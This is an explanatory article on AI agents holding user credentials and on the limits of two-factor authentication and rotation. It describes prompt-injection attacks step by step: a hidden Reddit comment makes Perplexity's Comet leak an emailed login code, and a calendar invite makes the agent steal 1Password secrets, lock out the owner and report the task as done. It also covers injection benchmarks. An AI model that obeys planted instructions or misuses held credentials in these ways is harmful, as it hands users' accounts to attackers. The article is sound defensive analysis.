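# AI agents with access to user credentials: why two-factor authentication and password rotation do not cover the risk

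## What a login proves, and what an agent holds after it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a mailbox, a file system and the programming interfaces of other services. It uses these tools to carry out a user's tasks, like answering mail, booking a flight or updating customer records. Most of that work happens inside accounts, so the agent needs credentials. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, a one-time code, the cookie that keeps a browser signed in, an access token or an API key (a long string that a program uses to identify itself to a service).

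People and companies protect their accounts largely through two practices. Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second, independent proof besides the password at login. Rotation replaces a password or key with a new one, on a schedule or after a leak. Both are meant to stop a stranger from using a stolen secret. An agent adds a different risk, because text in a web page or an email can steer it. The agent is usually already signed in when it reads that text, so the text's author never has to log in. How much 2FA and rotation still protect the account depends on what a login proves, and for how long.

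### One login

Suppose a user signs in to her webmail by typing a password, which the service compares with the scrambled copy it keeps. The service then asks for a six-digit code from an app on her phone. The password is something she knows and the phone is something she has, so a thief who bought her password in a leaked list has only one of the two factors. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies and which many companies follow, requires two distinct factors at the middle of three levels of assurance.

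Once both proofs pass, the service generates a random string, the session secret, and sends it to her browser, which normally keeps it in a cookie and attaches it to every later request. NIST's *Session Management* makes possession of this secret the basis for continuing the session. This arrangement is sensible because people who must prove their identity at every click find workarounds that undo the security of the login.

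When she opens a message forty minutes later, the service checks that the cookie belongs to a live session and that her account may open that message. It does not check the password or the phone again. Some services ask for a new proof of identity before a sensitive step such as changing the recovery address, and some monitor the session for signs of fraud, which NIST permits but does not require. Otherwise the main limit is time. At the middle level, NIST recommends a new login after 24 hours at most. It also recommends a renewed proof after one hour without activity, for which the password or a fingerprint is enough. At the lowest level, the recommended maximum is 30 days between logins. An agent clicking through a mailbox resets the one-hour clock just as the owner would, so that limit may never be reached while the agent works.

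A login proves that someone had the password and the phone at one moment. The session cookie then keeps the user logged in, and an ordinary cookie works for whoever presents it, though newer schemes tie the cookie to a key on the device. In a companion to an earlier edition of its guidelines, NIST rated session hijacking as damaging as a failure of the login itself.

### One grant

The second common route into an account avoids sharing the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, specified a way for a program to obtain limited access to a service after an approval step with the account's owner. OAuth is now the ordinary way to connect one online service to another. Google documents its version in detail. If the user wants an assistant to manage her calendar, the sequence runs roughly like this:

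1. The assistant's maker registers the program with Google and receives an identifier for it, usually with a secret of its own.
2. The assistant sends the user's browser to Google with a list of scopes. A scope names the resources and operations that the program wants, for example reading and writing calendar events.
3. The user logs in at Google, with her second factor if she has set one up, and Google asks whether she grants the listed permissions.
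4. If she agrees, Google hands the assistant a short code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
5. The assistant attaches the access token to each request, and Google accepts requests that fall within its scope.
6. When the access token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token and gets a new one.

By design, the user takes part only in steps 2 and 3. The design has advantages, because the assistant never sees her password and a token for the calendar does not give access to her contacts. But a scope limits the kinds of operation a token permits, not their purpose, so a token that permits sending mail can be used to send any mail to anybody for any reason.

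Step 6 involves a check. When Microsoft lengthened the life of its refresh tokens in 2017, it explained that its system checks at each renewal whether the user and the device still meet the organisation's access rules. Nobody asks the user whether she still wants the assistant to act, or whether she asked for its latest action. NIST says that a service must not treat an access token as a sign that the user is present, and that tokens may stay valid long after she has left.

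On Microsoft's current platform, a refresh token lasts 90 days by default, or 24 hours for applications that run entirely inside a web page. Microsoft also issues a new refresh token each time one is used, so the 90-day lifetime hardly limits an agent that runs daily.

### What the protections are built to stop

2FA stops a login with a stolen password as long as whoever has the password cannot also reach the second factor. For codes sent over a separate channel, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* prohibits the device from leaking information from one channel to the other without the user's participation, and prohibits services from using email as the channel. Many consumer services email codes anyway, and an agent with access to the mailbox can read them. Even when the factors are independent, NIST classes both passwords and typed one-time codes as vulnerable to phishing, because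 a fake login page can collect both and pass them on within seconds.

Rotation shortens the life of a stolen secret. For passwords NIST has turned against doing this by the calendar: services must not require periodic changes, though they must force a change when there is evidence of compromise. The usual argument is that people who have to invent a new password every quarter choose a slight variation on the old one. None of this applies to the random keys that programs hold, and rotating those remains ordinary practice in cloud security, as Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, observes. (Kenneth Hartman teaches at SANS, a security training institute, and has proposed a credential system of his own for agents, so he is not a neutral party on what agents need.)

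Revocation ends access that a service has already issued. It is easy to assume that a password change does the same. Sometimes it does. Microsoft publishes the rule for its identity platform, which handles the logins of a great many employers and schools, and the main rows look like this:

| Event | Cookie from a password login | Refresh token from a password login | Refresh token from a login without a password | Refresh token held by a server-side program |
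|---|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| The user changes the password | ends | ends | survives | survives |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | ends | ends | ends | ends |
| The user signs out everywhere | ends | survives | survives | survives |
| The user or an administrator revokes the tokens | ends | ends | ends | ends |

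The last column matters most here because an agent that a vendor hosts would normally be what Microsoft calls a confidential client, a program that can keep a secret of its own, typically because it runs on a company's servers. If a user grows suspicious of such an agent and changes her password, she locks out any thief who knew the old one but leaves the agent's refresh token working. Whether an administrator's password reset revokes that token depends on where the administrator does it, and a reset in Microsoft's Azure portal does not revoke it.

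According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a Google account's password cancels both access and refresh tokens that carry permission to read mail. The exceptions include scripts built on Google's Apps Script platform and the sync token of an Android phone on which the user makes the change. A mail program already connected over the older IMAP protocol can keep working until its access token expires, usually within an hour. The rule is about mail, and Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support note from a company that sells calendar and mail connections, reports that a grant for the calendar alone survives a password change.

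Users cannot be expected to memorize these tables. It is safest to assume that changing a password protects against people who know it, and that access issued to a program must be revoked separately.

### Four ways an agent comes to hold authority

Agents differ a good deal in what they can reach, and the difference comes from how they got their access.

1. The user puts a password in the prompt. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, describe agents that start a fresh browser with no cookies and log in with whatever the task supplies. The password then sits in the model's context, the body of text from which the model works out its next step.
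2. The user lets the agent work in a signed-in browser. An agent installed as a browser extension inherits the open tabs and live sessions of the person who installed it. Others run in a remote browser, and some of these, such as OpenAI's Operator, let the user log in there and preserve that state for later tasks.
3. The user approves an OAuth grant, and the agent receives tokens within the approved scopes.
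4. A developer stores an API key where the agent's software can use it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, lists payment keys, customer-database tokens and infrastructure credentials among the things that such agents hold.

In the first three arrangements, the login may well require a second factor once, before the agent starts work. In the fourth, there is generally no person at a login screen to provide one.

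A single agent can also hold several credentials. Hartman gives the example of an agent that watches a company's cloud systems. It reads performance data from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a ticket in the Jira tracking system when something looks wrong, and notifies the engineer on call through Slack. Even if each of those four credentials is as narrow as its job allows, whoever steers the agent has all four.

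### Instructions that arrive in the content

An agent is fairly easy to steer because the model receives the user's request and the text of a web page in one stream of input and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

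Shapira and colleagues divide the attack into four stages. An attacker first places text where agents will come across it, such as in a product review, a forum post or an advertisement. The agent then collects the page, including the planted text. The model treats that text as a legitimate part of the task and changes its plan. Finally, the agent carries out the new plan with whatever privileges it has. The attacker never breaks into the website, the browser or the user's account, and may need only permission to post a comment.

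Not every instruction in outside content is an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies an action as the result of indirect prompt injection only if the instruction behind it came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. An oven temperature in a recipe meets only the first condition, and an agent helping a user cook should follow it. An email that gets a summarising agent to send customer records to an outside address meets both.

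Shapira and colleagues tried nine kinds of harmful action on four agents and report success rates of 80 to 100 per cent, but the agents were 2025 products and the researchers chose the payloads themselves. Mellafe Zuvic more recently tested 27 models in a sandbox that no real secret could leave. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in about 60 per cent of trials on average, fifteen flagship models in about 19 per cent, and one flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in none. Rates varied widely within each group, and they count attempts, not what a well-guarded product would let through. The flagship models clearly resist better, but an attacker who can leave the same text in a thousand places does not need a high success rate, and companies have an obvious reason to run cheaper models on high-volume work.

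### The compiler that overwrote the bills

This kind of failure is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file of their own to receive debugging output, but one user learned the name of the billing file and gave the compiler that instead. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing records were lost.

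The user had no right to access that file, but he hadn't stolen a password, and the compiler had no bug in the usual sense. Hardy argued that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong the day the staff added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on his behalf.

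Hardy found problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files and there would be more. Tymshare added a way for the program to declare which authority it was using, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A user who may not write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler, and so cannot trick it into writing there.

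Siu and colleagues put the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) belongs to R when party a may access resource b. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks the company's assistant for everybody's salary. The employee doesn't have access to the salary database, but the assistant does, and it answers.

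Who takes the user's place when the instruction comes from injected text? The author of that text. A stranger may not read the victim's mailbox, the victim's agent may, and the stranger's email directs the agent:

(author, mailbox) ∉ R, but (agent, mailbox) ∈ R.

This substitution goes a step beyond Siu and colleagues, who keep the authenticated user in the directing role and treat injected text as a separate attack with its own test, but it fits the way Mellafe Zuvic and Hartman use the term. It also shows why the injected version is harder to catch. The natural remedy for the salary request is to make the assistant act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. A personal agent already has the user's permissions, and (user, mailbox) belongs to R, so a check on whether this user may forward this message will pass. To refuse the request, the mail service would need information about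 whose instruction led to it, which an ordinary cookie or token does not carry. Siu and colleagues define a function that would trace each action back to the input behind it, and they present it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

The software around the model could at least examine each action before carrying it out. Mellafe Zuvic looked for such a check in the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building agents, and of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed with the values the model has filled in. If a model with access to a payout tool proposes the attacker's account number, the call goes ahead unless the developer has added a check, because the number is in the right format and the tool is permitted.

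### A leaked secret and a misused one

Two different things can go wrong with an agent's credentials, and they call for different remedies.

One risk is disclosure, in which an attacker obtains the secret itself, such as a password, cookie, token or key, and uses it from his own machine for as long as it works. He doesn't need to deceive a model to do this. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway program that stores companies' keys for many AI services. By Hartman's account, they also harvested cloud credentials and database passwords, in an attack that affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. How well traditional measures work against disclosure depends on the secret. If a password leaks, 2FA can still block the thief. A leaked cookie or token represents a login that has already happened, so 2FA does not stop its use, and the remedy is to revoke it or wait for it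 to expire.

The other is misuse without disclosure. The agent keeps its secret but uses it on the attacker's behalf, as the Tymshare compiler used its licence. The request reaches the service from the user's own session or with a properly issued token, so there is no unfamiliar login for 2FA to interrupt and no stolen copy of the secret for a password change to cancel. Stopping the agent or revoking its access ends the misuse. Misuse can also lead to disclosure, since an attacker may direct an agent to read out a password or key, after which he no longer needs the agent.

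Suppose an operator replaces a key every T days, and a thief copies it at a uniformly random moment in that interval. The thief can then use the key for T/2 days on average. That is 45 days with 90-day rotation, and 30 minutes with an access token that lasts one hour. This reduction by a factor of 2,160 is why security engineers like short-lived tokens.

The averages make slow rotation look somewhat safer than it is. The chance that a stolen 90-day key still works d days after the theft is 1 − d/90, which is 92 per cent after a week, and a thief with a script may need only minutes. The half-hour figure holds only if the thief got the access token alone. If he also has the refresh token and whatever else the service requires at renewal, he can keep fetching new access tokens as the agent would.

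A hijacked agent, unlike a thief, receives each new key from the operator, because it needs the key for its work. It goes through four or five keys a year with 90-day rotation, or 24 a day with one-hour tokens, and always has a valid one. The interval T therefore doesn't affect how long the misuse lasts. The misuse begins when the agent starts following the planted instruction and ends when it stops following it, or when somebody stops the agent or withdraws its access. That may take a single task, or much longer if the instruction gets into the notes that some agents keep between sessions, an attack that Siu and colleagues call memory poisoning.

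Rotating a key would interrupt a hijacked agent only if the agent didn't receive the new key. That would also interrupt its legitimate work, so it would amount to revoking the agent's access. Short-lived tokens still limit the damage if the agent leaks one, but a hijacked agent can make a payment or forward a mailbox in seconds, while its token is still valid.

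## Comet reads a one-time code from the user's mailbox

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its built-in agent can read pages, open sites, click and type in the browser where the user is already signed in to her accounts. In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the rival browser company Brave, found that a stranger's comment on a web page could steer this agent into giving away the user's Perplexity account. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described the attack on 20 August, with a recorded demonstration. Brave had a commercial interest in the result because it was developing its own browsing agent, and it found the flaw while examining competing products.

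### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

The victim opens a Reddit thread and clicks the button that asks Comet to summarize the page. The rest of the attack requires no action from her.

The attacker had already posted a comment in the thread and hidden its text behind Reddit's spoiler tag so that casual readers wouldn't see it. Sites that publish strangers' comments normally strip out program code, because it could run in other readers' browsers. This comment contained only plain prose, which was harmless to anyone reading it in an ordinary browser. But Comet passed part of the page to its language model without separating the user's request from the page's text, and the model followed the comment as if the user had written it.

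Comet first opened the user's account page on Perplexity and copied her email address. The page requires a login, but Comet was using the user's own session, so Perplexity's servers returned the page as they would have for her.

Next the agent tried to log in to Perplexity with that email address. A signed-in user wouldn't normally get a login form, so the injected text sent the agent to a variant of the site's URL where the existing session did not apply. Perplexity then emailed a one-time code. Only the owner of the mailbox should see this code, so a stranger who enters someone else's address normally can't log in.

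The user was also signed in to Gmail, so the agent opened her inbox and read the code. Any second factor on her Google account would not have stopped the agent, because she would already have passed it when she signed in.

Finally, the agent posted the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment. Reddit requires an account to post replies, so the user was presumably signed in there too. A filter that blocks traffic to unfamiliar servers would not have stopped this, because the data went to Reddit, the site she was visiting.

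The attacker could then read the reply, enter the address and the code on his own computer, and take over the Perplexity account. One-time codes usually expire within minutes, so he would have to act quickly, but a script could watch the thread for the reply. The attacker logs in only at this last stage. Before that, the agent misused sessions the user had opened, and ended up disclosing a code that the attacker could use without the agent.

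### Why the same-origin policy does not restrain the agent

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one origin from reading or changing another origin's content without permission from that other origin. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, and roughly corresponds to a site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user who has a malicious page open in one tab and her bank in another. The policy prevents the malicious page from accessing the bank's page or cookies.

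The policy governs the code in web pages and has never restricted the user, who can copy an account number from her bank's page and paste it into any form. In an ordinary browser, the user herself carries information between tabs, as the University of Washington put it when announcing the research.

Comet's agent read the code on Gmail's page and typed it into Reddit's comment box, as the user could have done. The browser's same-origin policy permits both actions. Cross-origin resource sharing, which lets a site's operator allow other sites' scripts to read its data, was also irrelevant because no script from Reddit tried to read Gmail's data.

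The arrangement used to be safe enough because few people would paste a login code into a public thread just because a stranger asked. With an agent, the separation between sites depends on whether the model refuses such a request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several products the policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

The researchers tested seven browsers with AI features in late January and early February 2026, using an attack that didn't need another tab. A malicious page displays a sensitive site inside a frame, and the user asks for a summary. Following injected instructions, the agent includes the framed content in its summary and enters the summary into a form, which submits itself to the attacker. This worked in the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers also found the preconditions for it in Comet, Chrome with Gemini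 and Claude for Chrome, but did not demonstrate the whole attack in those browsers. The attack requires the sensitive site to allow other pages to frame it and to have fairly loose cookie settings, which many banks would not have. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection.

Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge and Firefox did better, largely because their agents could do less. The most restrictive products gave the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, which is safer but prevents much of what people want a browsing agent to do. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. The security firm had demonstrated data theft against products it did not name, after the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

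### When the emailed code is the whole login

In Brave's demonstration, the attacker needed only an email address and the code sent to it to log in to the Perplexity account. The login required no password, so its only factor was control of the mailbox, which the agent had. The demonstration therefore did not bypass 2FA on that account.

If Perplexity had required a password before emailing the code, the attacker could not have logged in with only the address and the code. But many services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and an agent with access to the mailbox can open that link as easily as it can read the code. When someone can get both the password and the code through the same mailbox, requiring both protects the account no better than requiring one. NIST's ban on sending such codes by email seems justified here.

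A second factor can stop this kind of takeover only if the hijacked agent can neither read nor operate it. The common methods differ a good deal in this respect. The comparison below is based on how each method works and assumes the agent controls a browser on the user's computer.

| Method | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent complete a login with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code by email | Yes, if the mailbox is signed in | Yes |
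| Code by SMS | Not if it appears only on a separate phone; yes if the user's texts also appear in a browser tab | Yes, once it has the code |
| Authenticator app | Not on a separate phone; possibly if a password manager on the computer generates the codes | Yes, once it has the code |
| Passkey | No, because there is no code to read | Normally only if the user confirms with a fingerprint, face or PIN; an unlocked password manager may ask for less |
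| Hardware key | No | Only if the user touches the key |

SMS and authenticator codes are safe from the agent only while they appear somewhere it can't read. A user can change that without thinking of it as a security decision. If she links her phone's messages to her computer for convenience, or moves her codes into a password manager, the agent can reach the second factor. In a later attack on Comet, the agent opened an unlocked password vault. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the investor Menlo in which 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 31 per cent to their messaging apps. Login codes are sent to email and to some messaging apps. Typing a code by hand doesn't fully protect it either. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some browser agents could read what a user types into a masked field such as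 a password box.

With a passkey or hardware key, the device signs a challenge from the site with a private key it holds, and the signature is valid only for that site and that login attempt. The agent would have had nothing to post on Reddit that let the attacker log in elsewhere. A hardware key also requires a touch, which software cannot supply. The touch proves that someone is at the computer, but a user who believes her agent needs the key to finish a task may well touch it without knowing what she is approving.

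Account recovery is a weak point even then. If a service accepts a passkey but also emails a login link to anyone who claims to have lost the passkey, an agent that reads the mailbox can request the link and use it to log in.

If the Perplexity account had required a hardware key, with no email fallback, the attacker could not have logged in. The agent would still have had access to every other message in Gmail. Changing passwords after the theft would have done little. The Perplexity login had used no password, and a new Gmail password might have protected the mailbox but would have left the attacker signed in to Perplexity. The effective remedy is to end all sessions on the stolen account before the attacker changes the recovery address.

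### The fixes

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July and put in a first fix. Brave tested again the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent further details. On 11 August it gave a week's notice that it would publish, and on 13 August a final test suggested that the flaw was fixed. Brave published on 20 August. It later added a note to the post saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

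The trouble with the patches is that an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways, whereas a programmer can fix an ordinary software bug for every input by correcting the faulty line. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the content of pages. Simon Willison, a programmer who had by then been writing about prompt injection for nearly three years, replied that nobody had shown a convincing way to do this. In his blog post *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), which takes its title from Brave's, he strongly expected that an agentic browser extension could not be built safely at all.

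### Do better models solve the problem?

Models have improved a great deal since then, and some people now think Willison was too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on Anthropic's test of its own Claude Opus 5, which was not hijacked in any of 129 browser scenarios.

The details are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July. Anthropic built 129 browser environments that its models had not seen in training, and placed attacks by professional testers where the agent was certain to come across them. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran the models once without additional safeguards and once with "auto mode", which adds a check on the content coming in and another on the actions going out. These are the results for models that reason at length before acting:

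| Model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, auto mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

This is progress, but the table gives limited support to the idea that more capable models are safer. Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws, yet without safeguards it did about as badly as the older Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, did best. Software around the model accounted for Mythos 5's entire drop from 71 broken scenarios to none, so a company that puts the same model into a browser without such software should expect results closer to those in the left-hand columns.

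The average rates also don't show how concentrated the failures are. The attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.70 per cent of 1,290 attempts, or about 48 times, all in 11 scenarios. In those 11, it worked more than four times in ten, so an attacker who finds one of them doesn't need many attempts.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Even that bound assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, though it also points out that real attackers usually can't practise against the exact system they are targeting.

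Comparisons between tests are unreliable. In an earlier browser evaluation, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment, and 8.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. In the newer test, 31.5 per cent succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse, because the attacks and environments had changed.

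The measured success rate of prompt injection against OpenAI's models depends heavily on the test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August update to its system card put the average success of indirect injections at 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and cover several kinds of agent work, including browsing. Direct attacks on Sol, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time.

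The same three models rank in the opposite order on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios of coding, computer use and tool use. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against Sol, 30.4 per cent against Terra and 43.9 per cent against Luna. The rate was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic. Anthropic, which reports these results, ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

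The number of attempts matters a lot in figures like these. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 20 per cent of the time, more than six times as often. If the attempts were independent, that figure would have been 38 per cent. It was lower presumably because attacks almost never work in some scenarios.

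*FrontierBreach*, an outside test of newer models by PromptArmor, places attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a reason to find failures, whereas developers have a reason to find few. In its November 2026 results, attack success rates with five attempts ranged from 2.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 per cent for Grok 4.5. GPT-6 Astra was at 7.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 were both at 10.0. Opus 5's rate was five times its rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, with a third of the attempts. These are not browser tests, and outsiders have little data for comparing models on browser use. When VentureBeat looked at the developers' safety documents for the models of spring 2026, only Anthropic had published an injection rate for browser use.

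Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment that gives some reason to doubt that developers can train the remaining failures away. Researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained a version of it on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Against attacks that neither version had seen, the one trained on the larger collection did worse, with 19 of 40 tasks hijacked at its weakest, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers explain that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection did not contain many more distinct kinds of attack.

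Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks already known to be vulnerable. They also built a better method, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check each action against the user's request. With this method, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks.

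OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for the agent in Atlas, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that it is not a problem that can be solved once and set aside. Better models and safeguards make Brave's attack much less likely to work on a current, well-guarded product. But if an injection does get through, the agent can still read the user's mailbox, as Comet could in 2025, so it matters which second factor protects the accounts linked to that mailbox.

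### How common injections are on the public web

The risk to an ordinary user also depends on how often their agent encounters planted instructions. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, used a Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They needed this filtering because most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

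Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners planted pranks to change an assistant's tone, while others wanted to influence how AI tools summarize their pages, promote their business, or keep AI agents away. The researchers found a few crude attempts to steal data. They also found several instructions telling an agent to delete the files on its user's machine, but thought those instructions were unlikely to succeed. They saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

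The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are now more capable and attackers can use them to automate their work.

The archive leaves out most social media, and Brave planted its instructions in a social media comment. It also leaves out private email, which an attacker can send directly to the person whose agent he wants to reach.

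## Comet opens an unlocked 1Password vault

In Brave's demonstration, Comet's agent reached one account through a code in the user's mailbox. A password manager holds the logins to nearly all of a person's accounts, and 1Password, a popular one, has been available in Comet since September 2025. 1Password (2025) announced this on its forum and promised the same encryption as in any other browser. Customers replied with questions and concerns.

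Researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, then tested Comet with 1Password. *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, describes two attacks that start with a calendar invitation. In one, the agent reads a login from the user's vault and sends it to the attacker. In the other, the agent takes over the whole 1Password account.

### Two secrets for a new device

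1Password keeps a user's logins in encrypted vaults. To open them on a new device, the user needs both an account password, which they memorize, and the Secret Key, a string of 34 letters and numbers that the software generates on the user's device and the company never receives. The encryption key depends on both.

1Password estimates that a memorized account password has about 40 bits of entropy on average. That corresponds to 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, equally likely possibilities, and a computer trying a million a second would get through them in 13 days. The Secret Key has 128 bits. Someone who stole the encrypted data from the company's servers would therefore have to search

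2^40 × 2^128 = 2^168

combinations, which is hopeless. The Secret Key also protects a user who gives away her account password on a fake login page, because the thief can't sign in on his own computer with the password alone.

1Password stores the Secret Key in the apps and browsers where the user has already signed in, so that they don't have to type its 34 characters every day. On those devices, the account password alone opens the vault.

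### Unlocked for eight hours

The browser extension requires even less from the user once it is unlocked. In the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. This matches the limit on Mac and Windows under "Balanced", the middle of 1Password's three presets. Quitting the browser always locks the extension.

While it was unlocked, the extension also signed the browser in to 1Password.com, where users can open their vaults and manage their accounts. A later advisory from 1Password explains the mechanism. The web page requests the authentication details from the extension, and the extension supplies them if the page's address is on a fixed list of the company's own. The user types nothing. This check keeps out fake websites, but it can't tell whether the user or an agent opened the real one. (1Password wrote the advisory because Guy Fischman, an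 outside researcher, had found the list of addresses too broad. It has since narrowed the list, but the agent in Zenity's attack visited the genuine sign-in page.)

A user who unlocked the extension at 9 a.m. to log in to one site could therefore give Comet's agent access to her vault until 5 p.m.

### The agent reads a stored login

The invitation looks like an ordinary meeting. The attacker's instructions are further down in the description, where the user is unlikely to look, but the agent reads the whole text when she asks it to deal with the meeting. It then proceeds as follows:

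1. The agent opens the 1Password website, and the extension signs it in.
2. It searches for a stored login, opens the entry and reveals the password, which the page hides by default.
3. It opens a web address on the attacker's server that contains the username and password. For the browser this is a normal page load, and the server records the address.
4. It returns to the calendar and reports that it has finished the task.

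All of this runs in Comet's side panel while the user keeps looking at her calendar. Zenity Labs opened the panel in its recording so viewers could follow the steps.

Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, and the user doesn't have to open a malicious link or approve a step. But she does have to ask the agent to handle the invitation, and the extension has to be unlocked at the time. An email or a shared document could carry the same instructions as the calendar invitation. The recording shows that the attack was possible in late 2025, but Zenity Labs published no success rate, so we don't know how often it would have worked.

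According to *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), the extension fills a login only on the site where that login belongs, which protects against fake pages. This didn't help here because the agent read the password in the vault itself. Hall and Sen also note that the extension can't export a whole vault and gives access to one item at a time, but that would slow an agent less than a person. At one item a minute, an agent could open 480 items in eight hours if the extension stayed unlocked and the user noticed nothing.

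### The agent changes the account password

The second attack starts with the same kind of invitation, but the agent goes on to the account settings and starts a password change. 1Password asks for the current password first. This is the kind of renewed check before a sensitive step that should stop someone who has only an open session. But the extension filled in the current password for the agent, as it would for any saved login. (This presumably requires the user to have saved her 1Password password in 1Password.)

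The agent then changed the password to one the attacker had chosen. After a password change, 1Password prompts the user to download a new Emergency Kit, a document meant to help her if she can't sign in. It contains the account's email address and full Secret Key. The agent took both from the kit and sent them to the attacker by loading another page.

The attacker could now sign in on a new device, unless the account had a second factor. The Secret Key's 128 bits did not protect the account because he never had to guess the key.

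In this attack, the agent changed the password on the attacker's behalf. People normally change a password to shut an attacker out, but Zenity notes that this change locks out the owner.

### What 2FA stops

According to Zenity Labs, 2FA on the 1Password account would have stopped the takeover at the last step. For example, a user who has registered a hardware key needs it to sign in on a new device, according to 1Password's instructions. The attacker would have the email address, the new password and the Secret Key, but not the hardware key.

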